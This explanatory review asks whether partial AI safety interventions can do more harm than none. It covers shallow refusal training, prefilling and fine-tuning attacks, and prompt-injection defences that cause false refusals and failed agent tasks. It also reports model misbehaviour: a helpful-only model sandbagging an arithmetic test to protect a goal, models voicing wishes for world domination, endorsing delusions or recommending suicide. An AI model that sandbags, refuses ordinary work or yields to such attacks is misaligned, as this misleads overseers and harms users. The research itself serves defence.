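# Can a partially applied safety intervention be worse than none at all?

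## What dose means, and what counts as worse than none

A safety intervention on an AI model is a change that developers make to the model, or to the data that shapes it, so that it does less harm. They may train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, try to erase what it knows about making weapons, or adjust its internal signals while it runs. Each of these can be applied in different amounts, or doses. A developer can use a hundred safety examples or a hundred thousand, and usually stops well short of the maximum, because training costs money and heavy safety training tends to make the model less useful. In some experiments, a small or incomplete dose made things worse than no intervention at all, so developers can't assume that a partial dose gives partial protection. When a partial dose does harm, it matters whether the remedy is to do more or to stop.

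Public health researchers have long plotted the effect of measures such as seatbelt laws against their dose. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of simulated groups of AI agents, draws a comparison with this research and cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that car safety rules made each crash less severe but could also make crashes more frequent, because drivers took more risks.

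### Fine-tuning, refusals and attack success rate

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change the model's behaviour. In instruction fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer, and the model learns to follow requests, including malicious ones. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, read 50 answers that an open model with only general instruction training gave to malicious instructions, and judged 44 of the answers unsafe.

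In refusal training, the traditional remedy, developers add examples of the model declining harmful requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI does this in two stages. In the supervised stage, the model learns to imitate worked answers. In the reinforcement stage, it writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Under refusal training, the score depends on whether the model correctly refused. This made the model's behavior brittle. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about pyrotechnics, but refused to give the same information when the wording hinted at bad intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the score to helpfulness multiplied by safety, so a plainly unsafe answer scores zero however useful it is.

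To test whether a model's refusals hold, testers send it harmful requests, often in disguise, and a judge (usually another model) decides which replies count as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get a harmful reply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that published rates often can't be compared simply, because they differ in the requests, the judge and the number of tries each request gets. It likens this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Anyone comparing doses therefore has to keep everything else about the test the same.

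They also have to decide what counts as harm. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) follows several models through repeated passes over an ordinary instruction dataset and scores them with two automated judges, one for harmful content and one for compliance with the request. For a model with one billion parameters, harmful content went down between the first pass and the fifth while compliance went up overall, so whether the model became safer depends on the judge. The two scores can differ because a model can reply to a dangerous request with something harmless that isn't a refusal.

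### Doses and their scales

The dose is how much of an intervention someone applies, on a stated scale. The baseline is the same model at dose zero, tested the same way. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, the dose is the number of safety examples added to 20,000 general instructions. They trained separate models with 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 safety examples. Harmfulness scores began to fall at 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial drop.

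Other interventions need other scales. The values below are illustrations.

| Intervention | What developers do | Example of a dose scale |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Teach the model to refuse or answer safely | How far into an answer the training reaches: 0, 5 or 50 words |
| Defence training | Mix safety examples into other fine-tuning data | Share of safety examples: 0%, 1%, 10% |
| Diluting or correcting harmful data | Add good examples to bad ones, or train on good ones afterwards | Number of good examples: 0, 100, 10,000 |
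| Unlearning | Train the model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge | Number of unlearning steps: 0, 50, 500 |
| Steering | Add a direction to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output | Steering strength, the multiplier on that direction: 0, 1, 4 |
| Adversarial training | Train on inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes | Perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to a pixel: 0, 2 or 8 steps out of 255 |
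| Partial coverage | Treat only some of the data, the training run or the agents in a group | Share covered: 0%, 50%, 100% |

Some of these scales have a maximum, such as the share of a dataset covered, which can't exceed 100%. Steering strength and the number of training examples have no maximum, so for them "full dose" can only mean the largest dose that someone has tried or would plausibly use.

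### Two claims about a curve

Write H(d) for the harm a model does at dose d, on whatever measure the tester has chosen. H(0) is the baseline. People who say that a partial intervention is worse than none may mean either of two things:

- Claim A: some dose does more harm than none. For at least one d above zero, H(d) is greater than H(0).
- Claim B: the worst dose lies between zero and full. Harm climbs to a peak and then comes down, so that past the peak more of the same intervention helps.

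Claim B implies claim A, since a peak above both ends of the curve is above the baseline, but the reverse does not hold, because harm might rise and stay high. Even under claim B, harm may fall from its peak without dropping below the baseline. The distinction matters to someone halfway through an intervention because claim A alone is a reason to turn back, while claim B may be a reason to continue.

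An invented curve shows how a peak can arise. It describes no real model.

H(d) = 0.20 + 0.15(1 - e^(-10d)) - 0.30(1 - e^(-d))

The baseline harm is 0.20. The middle term is a side effect that adds up to 0.15, and the last term is a benefit that removes up to 0.30 but grows much more slowly with dose. At d = 0.2, the side effect has reached 86% of its final size and the benefit only 18%, so harm is about 0.275, very near its peak. At higher doses the benefit catches up, and harm returns to the baseline around d = 0.69, then falls to 0.160 at d = 1 and 0.065 at d = 3. Harm peaks because the side effect grows faster than the benefit. If the side effect grew as slowly as the benefit, with both final sizes unchanged, harm would fall as soon as the dose rose above zero.

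Suppose a tester tries only d = 0 and d = 3. Harm drops from 0.20 to 0.065, so the intervention looks like a clear success, and the tester misses the doses between them that increase harm. A developer who later applies d = 0.2 to save money will cause more harm than with no intervention.

A tester who tries only d = 0 and d = 0.2 sees harm rise from 0.20 to about 0.275. This establishes claim A but not claim B, because different curves pass through the same two points. For example, the curve 0.20 + 0.087(1 - e^(-10d)), which has a side effect and no benefit, also gives about 0.275 at d = 0.2, but then levels off near 0.287 and never falls. The developer should continue if harm follows the first curve and stop if it follows the second, but they cannot tell which it follows from two points. They need at least one higher dose with less harm, which is why a dose sweep, a test at several strengths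 including zero, is much more informative.

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a case where claim A holds and the evidence for claim B is missing. They fine-tuned models on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, with and without safety data. The safety data was drawn at random from BeaverTails, a public collection, with one example added for every hundred task examples. Adding it raised the average attack success rate from 20.24% to 59.23% for Llama3-8B-Instruct and from 19.06% to 50.08% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Raising the share of BeaverTails data on one of the tasks reduced safety further. The researchers attribute the harm to noisy examples in the collection. The same share of data from another collection, Aegis, lowered Llama3's rate to 7.50%, which supports their view that data quality was the problem.

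Over-application produces yet another curve, in which harm falls to its lowest point at a middle dose and then rises. It is easy to confuse with claim B because both curves are non-monotonic, meaning that they change direction at some dose. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found an over-application curve in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. Before fine-tuning a model on risky advice, they trained it on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a specially marked context, hoping to confine the bad behaviour to that context. They tried nine doses, from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text). The smallest dose did little. At 300 million tokens the model gave risky advice in 26% of tests, the lowest rate of the nine, and at 1.8 billion the rate rose to 38%.

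Yet every model given a dose of 100 million tokens or more stayed well below the untreated model. The largest dose was therefore worse than the best one but still better than none. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that in large amounts the descriptions of misbehaviour may outweigh the condition attached to them. They trained only one model on these documents at each dose, so chance may explain part of the rise.

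### Three senses of "worse"

H(d) can include only measured harm, and "worse than none" has at least two other meanings that a single curve won't show.

In the simplest sense, a partial intervention is worse than none when it raises measured harm. The treated model does the harmful thing more often than the baseline, as Llama3 did with the BeaverTails examples.

Hidden harm is harm that remains after the usual tests have stopped showing it. For example, a developer might clean a bad dataset until the model passes its safety test, then deploy the model with less supervision. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) gives some reason to worry about this. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers to study emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrowly harmful examples. With 5% bad answers in the mix,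 the standard test found no misalignment, but a feature inside the model that the researchers associate with toxic characters had already become more active. At higher shares of bad data, the test detected misalignment too. The feature's activity is a warning sign, but it has not itself harmed anyone. A more direct case of hidden harm is conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt contains cues resembling the training context. In either case, the damage depends on people's trust, because they may watch a model that passes its test less closely than one that fails.

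Harm elsewhere means that the intervention damages some other property of the model, other people's data, or other systems. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, safety training on adversarial requests cut the success rate of one set of attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%. The same training raised refusals of harmless requests that merely looked like attacks from 20–22% to 74–84%, and refusals of plain harmless requests from 4.5% to at least 32%. Bianchi and colleagues found a similar effect in the model they trained on the most safety examples (2,000), which refused more than half of 50 safe questions, such as how to kill weeds. Whether such a model is worse than the untreated one depends on who uses it and for what, so its attack success rate is not enough to decide.

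### When "none" is not a clean baseline

All of this assumes that someone can test dose zero. If the intervention is added to an existing model, they can test the model as it was before. Dose zero is harder to test for safety training because the models companies release have already been through it, so researchers look for a stand-in. One candidate is a helpful-only model, which developers train to comply with every request so that they can measure, for instance, how much it knows about biological weapons.

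In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) examined five models without the usual refusals: helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. They were far from neutral. One of the Qwen versions, Jinx, suggested criminal acts and wished for world domination in reply to a standard set of eight open-ended questions. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 showed misalignment much more rarely, generally as a wish for fewer restrictions. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests. Most of the five endorsed users' delusions, and most kept helping with harmful requests even when instructed to refuse them. Evaluators might use a helpful-only model to measure dangerous capabilities, but helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed on an arithmetic test when a high score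 would threaten a goal it had, and it did so much more often than the ordinary version.

The researchers did not know how developers had made most of these models, so they trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, using examples of compliance with harmful requests plus some mathematics. Many of the same faults appeared, and misalignment generally grew as training went on. When they replaced the compliance examples with an equal quantity of harmless data in control runs, they saw no egregious misalignment. This suggests that the compliance examples caused the misalignment, rather than fine-tuning itself.

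The faults are not inevitable, though. When Khursheed and colleagues also trained the models on a written account of a coherent helpful-only character, misalignment fell and the models became easier to direct. However, they still endorsed delusions, and one variant underperformed on purpose more often than before. Models also have some dispositions before any fine-tuning. Some of the raw models often refused harmful requests after instruction training on only harmless mathematics.

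OpenAI ran into a similar problem in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Before any further fine-tuning, its helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned replies 7% of the time on the paper's misalignment test, and around half of those replies recommended suicide to a user who had asked a benign question about a problem in their life.

Abliteration, which removes refusals by editing a model's weights, does not give a clean zero-dose baseline either. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two models and their abliterated versions make 21,600 predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall, a task that no model refused. The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in one model family and 7.4 in the other. Their stated confidence fell slightly in the first family and rose in the second, so researchers could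 not subtract a standard correction.

A bad stand-in for the baseline can hide the harm done by a partial dose. Suppose the true baseline on the invented curve is 0.20, but the tester uses a helpful-only model whose training raised its harm to 0.30. The dose at 0.2, with harm of about 0.275, then looks like an improvement. A stand-in with leftover refusals can make a harmless dose look harmful. Zhang and colleagues avoided both errors by comparing each model with one that had gone through the same fine-tuning minus the safety data. If they had used the original Llama3 instead, their figure would have mixed the effect of the safety examples with the effect of learning mathematics or translation, which weakens refusals by itself.

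## Safety training that changes only the first words of an answer

Learning mathematics or translation weakens a chatbot's refusals, probably partly because those refusals depend on their first few words. A typical safety-trained model answers a dangerous request with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and the rest of the refusal follows from that phrase. Researchers call safety training shallow when it mainly changes these opening words. Shallow training is a partial intervention because it reaches only a short way into the answer, but ordinary tests make it look complete.

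### How a refusal comes to depend on its opening

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that depend on the request and everything written so far. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose a model without safety training starts to comply with a harmful request 70% of the time, and finishes 90% of the answers it starts. It then gives the full harmful answer 63% of the time. If safety training cuts the first number to 0.1% but leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 0.09%, and the model looks safe in testing. But anyone who can get the model to start the answer will still get the rest 90% of the time.

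The numbers in that example are invented, but *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that real models behave much like this. The researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models, which had no safety training. A GPT-4 judge rated 68.6% of Llama-2-7B's answers and 85.4% of Gemma-7B's as harmful. When the researchers made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Other refusal phrases worked less well, but none left a rate above 16.4%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows a refusal, so safety training only has to add the phrase. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version, began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

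To find out whether training had changed anything else, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models at each position in an answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. At position k it is

D(k) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

where p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, q(v) is the untrained model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all tokens. Both models see the same request and the same k − 1 tokens before it. If they agree exactly, D(k) is zero. To take an invented case with only two possible tokens, let the untrained model give a refusing token 10% and a complying token 90%, while the trained model gives them 99% and 1%. The divergence is about 2.2. If the models later give two tokens 50/50 and 52/48, it is less than 0.001.

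The researchers measured how much safety training changed each model's next-token predictions at each point in harmful answers taken from another model. For both Llama and Gemma, the difference is much larger over the first few tokens than later on. So once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts the next token much as it would without safety training.

Nothing in the usual training extends the change past the first few words. People who write example answers refuse from the first word, so the examples don't include answers that give half a bomb recipe and then stop. In reinforcement learning, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it writes hardly any partly harmful answers for the grader to penalise.

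*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. After "I cannot", the rest of a refusal is easy to predict, so training has little to correct. The paper proves that if, before safety training, the model gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε at every position beyond some point, then at the start of training the gradient of the token probabilities at those positions (how strongly they respond to a change in the model's weights) is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. With ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying C is about 0.14. In the paper's measurements on two Llama models, the probability of the next token rises sharply after the opening, but the paper treats values around 0.5 as already high, and at ε = 0.5 the factor is 1, so the bound is no smaller than C. The measurements therefore support a looser version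 of the theorem, which describes an idealised case.

It may not be the whole explanation either. Diffusion language models fill in and revise a whole passage over many steps instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that these models' refusals are also concentrated near the start, within the first 8% of steps and the first 2–8% of positions.

### When an answer starts without a refusal

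In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave essentially no harmful answers to direct requests. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose to 42.1%. With 40 tokens it was 57.0%, so the first five accounted for most of the increase.

Attackers can also influence the first words of an answer indirectly. One kind of attack adds text to the request to make a compliant opening more likely, and it succeeded on 36.5% of the same instructions. Another generates answers under many different sampling settings until one isn't a refusal. It succeeded on 54.9%, but it had dozens of tries at each request, so the figure is hard to compare with the others.

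Further fine-tuning can remove most of the refusals. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the rate, to 13.6% after ten steps on database queries and 22.1% after ten steps on dialogue summaries. After more than 600 steps, these rates were only slightly higher, at 14.9% and 25.5%, so nearly all of the increase came in the first ten steps.

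Their tentative explanation is that chat models also learn fixed openings for harmless requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task data usually starts with the answer. This mismatch causes large corrections to the first tokens, which disturb the refusal phrases in the same place. Their ablations fit this account. When they made the first ten training steps smaller, the final rates were only 3.3% for database queries and 3.8% for summaries.

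Against the 100 harmful examples, a penalty that held the first five tokens close to the original model's predictions kept the rate of harmful answers down to 4.6%, and the model could still learn ordinary tasks almost as well. A weak penalty spread evenly over all tokens left the rate at 86.2%, and starting the training gently made no difference.

### Training that reaches further into the answer

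The obvious remedy for safety training that changes only the first words of an answer is to train the later words too. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 "safety recovery examples," in which an answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. In training, they started half of the answers with up to 100 harmful tokens and the rest with none, and they mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. Because they had no access to Meta's original training pipeline, they added this training to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat.

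The success rate of a 40-token prefilling attack fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for the attack that adds text to requests, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for the one that varies sampling settings. The KL curve now stayed high well into harmful answers. The model's score on a test of general usefulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the model's safety training, but less completely, with a success rate of 55.2% compared with 88.9% for the original model.

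Training in stages, like adding recovery examples, can extend safety training past the first words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, with a version split into stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version. It also made the models more resistant to prefilling.

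In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests when their answers already begin with harmful text, using openings up to thousands of tokens long. With an opening of just 25 tokens, ordinary safety-trained models refused fewer than 10% of the requests in one collection, down from nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 held up better, but refused fewer than 25% after 100 tokens. A version of Google's Gemma-2-9B with Qi-style deeper training refused 58.1% after 500 tokens, against 0.4% for the ordinary version, but still failed on about four requests in ten. The researchers conclude that deeper training mostly moves the point of failure to later in the answer.

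The gain was also easy to lose. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the deeper model's refusal rate with a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%. The deeper model also did no better than the ordinary model against one attack that paraphrases requests. The attack succeeded 94% of the time against the deeper model and 92% against the ordinary one, a difference of one request in a test of 50.

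Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth is the right goal. They found that a short stretch of harmful text can derail an answer even after a long refusal, because the model continues whatever came last. A 200-word refusal therefore doesn't protect against harmful text inserted at word 201. They propose training the model to recover at any position. At each training step, their method samples places where harmful text might enter a refusal, finds the one from which the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, and trains the model to return to refusing from there. This made models more robust to such insertions, and they performed competitively with other defences against prefilling and several common attacks.

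Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, start earlier, during pretraining, when a model first learns language. They split the training text into segments of up to 100 words and used a small classifier to add a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each one. They followed each "unsafe" label with a marker that ends the text. They treated the fine-tuning answers in the same way, so the finished model labels what it has just written every few sentences.

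They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without these safety reflections. Both models also had ordinary safety training and refused nearly all direct requests. Under a prefilling attack, the model without reflections complied 64.24% of the time and the model with them 7.47%. Reflections also survived further fine-tuning when the developer mixed in a few of the original training examples and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without those two safeguards, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%. Nobody can make people who download an open model use them.

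### Putting the opening to use

Two other defences leave safety training concentrated in a few places and make use of that. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues noticed that a model's tendency to refuse is tied to the marker that opens its turn in a conversation, because refusals in training always come right after it. Their system pauses at intervals, adds the marker to a copy of the unfinished answer, and lets the model continue the copy for up to 20 tokens. If the continuation contains a refusal, the system stops the real answer. This reuses the same shallow training throughout the answer. When answers began with 500 tokens of harmful text, the system raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate from 0.4% to 90.8%.

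A second version replaces the extra writing with a simple classifier, which reads the model's activations at the inserted marker and stops the answer if they indicate harm. It caught all of the same requests. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, it still caught more than 99%, though that test used shorter openings of 100 tokens. So the model's activations distinguish harmful from harmless text long after its words have stopped doing so. The method works only where the operator controls how the model runs, and a few harmful words may appear before the system stops the answer.

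*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who spread a request over several innocent-looking messages, so that by the last message the natural way to begin a reply is to help. It trains the model to first write a line assessing what the user really wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then the reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision on the final turn. A simple rule can check the decision because each training conversation comes from a request already known to be harmful or benign. In another version, a separate model judges the reply, and the defending model may also redirect the user to something safe.

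With the rule-based reward, the share of safe replies across five sets of attacks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Both models did worst on conversations written by human attackers, where 58.5% and 75.2% of their replies were safe.

Ma and colleagues found a different KL curve when they compared the trained model with an untrained one given the same instructions to make an assessment and then decide whether to comply. The divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades once the reply begins. When they overwrote the decision with "refuse", even the untrained models gave only safe replies. Overwriting it with "comply" made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained ones remained far safer, so training had also changed the replies.

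But this protection still weakens deeper into the answer. When the researchers forced a refusal and then supplied the start of a harmful reply, the trained Llama model gradually lost its safety, and the trained Qwen model ended up no safer than the untrained one. Ma and colleagues did not set out to defend against attackers who can write part of the model's answer.

### Worse than no safety training?

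On ordinary requests, shallow training is far better than none. Llama-2-7B went from 68.6% harmful answers to none, and Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 2.1%.

The comparison is harder under attack because Qi and colleagues ran their prefilling tests only on models with safety training, so there is no matching figure for untrained ones. The trained model's 57.0% under attack can't fairly be compared with the untrained model's 68.6% without an attack, since an untrained model given the same harmful opening would probably exceed 68.6%. If the two models make nearly the same predictions once a harmful answer has begun, as the KL curve suggests, the trained model should be about as harmful as the untrained one, with no obvious reason to be more so. On this evidence, shallow training does not satisfy claim A, that some dose does more harm than none even though a larger dose clearly helps.

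Safety training can lead to higher measured harm in one known way. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a class of attack on open models that exploits the safety training itself to produce output roughly twice as harmful as that of the model without safety training. The attack generally works better when the safety training is stronger, so shallowness is not the cause and more safety training would not be a straightforward fix.

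The better-supported objection to shallow training is that it can hide harmful behavior. Li and colleagues' two models were almost indistinguishable on direct requests but differed by more than 50 percentage points under prefilling, where the user writes the start of the model's answer. A company that relied on the direct test might offer customers fine-tuning or prefilling, and so expose the behavior the test missed. It would have been more careful with a model that failed the direct test. None of these studies measured whether people take more risks with a shallowly trained model, so the danger of misplaced trust is plausible but untested.

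Some of the remedies did raise measured harm when researchers applied only part of them. Li and colleagues tried putting safety reflections into pretraining but not into fine-tuning. Under an attack that adds optimised text to requests, unsafe compliance on one collection of requests rose from 35.70% without any reflections to 60.15%. With reflections in both stages it was 1.56%. This looks like claim B, in which the worst dose lies between zero and full, but the effect depends on which half of the treatment is applied, since reflections in fine-tuning alone brought the rate down to 7.41%. The large rise also appeared in only one test. On a second collection of requests and under prefilling, the model with reflections only in pretraining was about one percentage point worse than the untreated one. Qi and colleagues found that this class of attack varies a good deal from run to run, which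 is another reason to treat a single large jump with caution.

Li and colleagues also varied the spacing of the reflections in smaller models, from every 100 words to every 1,000. Reflections every 100 words worked best on every test, but results did not consistently worsen as the spacing increased. In one test, unsafe compliance was 4.44% at 100 words, 29.77% at 200, 24.22% at 300 and 6.44% at 1,000. The comparison did not include a model with no reflections, so it cannot show whether infrequent reflections were worse than none.

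Ma and colleagues report a similar failure. When they trained Llama with the assessment but without the decision line, keeping the reward and training data the same, it became less safe than the undefended model against human attackers. In one version, giving the model the instructions without any training also lowered its safety score on those attacks, from 38.0% to 35.0%, but that difference is within the margin of error.

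Stronger protection can have side effects, mostly more refusals of harmless requests. On one test, Ma and colleagues' rule-based defence raised the rate of these refusals from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. On a second test, it brought both models above 50%. Deeper training has a less consistent effect. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that it made Llama-2 refuse more harmless requests, but slightly reduced Gemma-2's refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions, from 14.0% to 12.8%.

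## Defence training that leaves a model less safe than before

Shallow safety training changes too little of an answer, so under attack a model tends to be about as harmful as it was before the training. Some defence training may make a model less safe than before. A model can learn to react to words that often accompany attacks and become less cautious toward attacks that don't use them. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another can also make both refusals less likely, so that the model gives a harmful answer instead. The evidence for this second problem is stronger than for the first.

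### Learning what attacks look like

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the system will follow them. These attacks matter most for agents, which are models that use tools to open files, send messages or move money. Developers often defend an agent by fine-tuning its model on harmless and malicious examples, so that it obeys its user and ignores planted instructions.

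Li and Zhao (2026) tested three such defences in *The Autonomy Tax*. StruQ uses tags to separate instructions from outside material, and trains on 50,000 pairs of harmless and malicious examples. SecAlign uses preference training on 30,000 prompts, each with a safe answer and an unsafe one. Meta SecAlign, Meta's version, gives outside material its own message type, called "input". Li and Zhao compared the ordinary chat models with StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and with a Meta SecAlign version of Llama-3.1-8B.

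One proposed explanation is that the defended models learned surface cues. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of attacks and harmless examples, and the word "override" appears in 95% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless examples. A model that refuses whenever it sees "override" is right 96.5% of the time, so further training changes little. The model will then refuse a manual that explains how to override a timeout setting, and it will miss attacks that use other words.

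That would make the defence useless against some attacks, but it would not make the model less safe than before. The model becomes less safe only if training also weakens caution it already had. The harmless examples can do this, because they teach the model to comply whenever the cue is missing.

Li and Zhao tested for cues with 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation containing words common in attacks. The undefended Llama-3-8B refused none of them, the SecAlign version refused 24.6% and the StruQ version refused 70.5%. StruQ's refusals hardly depended on the subject. SecAlign refused only 1 of 30 general texts but 14 of 31 about security, which suggests that its refusals depended on both a suspicious word and a security topic. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) also summarises their earlier study, in which a single word associated with attacks raised false refusals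 by up to 50%.

Li and Zhao tested how the defences affected ordinary work by giving the agents 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a collection that covers office files, banking, travel and workplace chat. The tasks contained no real attacks, but they added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs. Each agent had ten steps. The table also includes results from their attack tests.

| Model | Defence | Attacks refused | Harmless texts refused | Failed at first step | Tasks completed |
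|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 82.7% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 12.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 18.0% | 54.5% | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 6.6% | 36.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 79.6% | 0.6% | Not given | Not given |
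| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 68.0% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 85.6% |

An agent takes its first step before it has seen any tool output, so the added phrases can't explain failures at that step. StruQ models mostly wrote malformed commands, while SecAlign models refused to use their tools. Li and Zhao checked that StruQ's tags did not cause the malformed commands.

One account is that early failures start loops that an agent can't escape. This fits Mistral with SecAlign, which finished one of the 97 tasks. It doesn't fit Llama-3-8B with StruQ, which finished 78 tasks although it began only 22 with a valid action, so it recovered from a bad first step at least 56 times. Either way, the lost work is a harm separate from the defence's effect on security.

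### How the hard attacks were chosen

The claim that the defences also reduced security depends on the attack column. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral, those figures come from a 350-item "challenging" set made up of 289 attacks and the 61 harmless texts. The attacks use false pretexts, disguised text, or instructions meant to replace the agent's task. On Llama-3-8B, both defences appear to have cut refusals by more than half.

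However, according to the appendix, Li and Zhao picked these attacks after running six models on 1,000 prompts. They chose 160 because an undefended model refused them and defended models complied, and the other 129 because those attacks got past several defences. Defended models had to fail on an attack for it to be included, so part of the gap comes from how the attacks were selected.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Two equally safe models, A and B, each refuse 90% of 1,000 attacks, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each will refuse about 90 attacks that the other lets through. A tester who keeps only the attacks that A refused and B missed will report a refusal rate of 100% for A and 0% for B.

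Li and Zhao acknowledge that the set is meant to show what kinds of failure occur, not to estimate how well a defence performs overall. The defences may still have made Llama-3-8B less safe, but the drops from 82.7% to 37.4% and 26.7% don't show by how much. Refusal rates on the full 1,000 prompts would help, but the paper reports StruQ and SecAlign results only for the chosen attacks. The harmless texts may have a similar problem, since Li and Zhao define that category as items the undefended model completes and the defended one refuses.

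The choice of the 160 attacks probably affected Mistral's results less than Llama's. Undefended Mistral refused only 37 of all 289 attacks, so most of the 160 must have been included because Llama refused them. SecAlign lowered Mistral's refusals and StruQ raised them, but the StruQ version refused harmless documentation three times as often as it refused attacks.

The Meta SecAlign figures are the paper's best evidence that a defence can be worse than none. Refusals fell from 79.6% to 68.0%, so the defended model let through 58 more attacks. The figures appear alongside the others in the paper, but they match a separate test on 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, since a false-refusal rate of 0.2% would be impossible with 61 texts. Nothing suggests that anyone chose those attacks for their results.

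In that test, however, the attacks arrived as ordinary user messages, whereas Meta had trained the model to distrust text marked as "input". When Li and Zhao marked the attacks as "input", the model refused 79.6% of them, the same as with no defence, and 3.6% of the harmless prompts.

Li and Zhao object that developers can't use the marker properly unless they already know which text is malicious. That seems too strong for agents, because software can mark everything a tool returns without judging whether it is malicious. They marked all tool output themselves in another test, where the agent completed 89.7% of tasks and never refused, although about a quarter of the tasks contained attack-like phrases. They count the lack of refusals as a failure to defend, but an agent that ignores a planted instruction and finishes its task has been defended successfully.

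### One dose is not a curve

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao go further and claim that "safety training is non-monotone", meaning that a defended model can be less safe than the model it started from (claim A). Their main example is a request to delete a user's account under the pretext of a software test, which the undefended model refused and the defended model carried out. They report that such attacks succeed 78% of the time, but they measured this rate on selected attacks.

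Each defence appears at only one strength, so even perfect data would allow only two-point comparisons. These could establish claim A, but not the change of direction that "non-monotone" implies.

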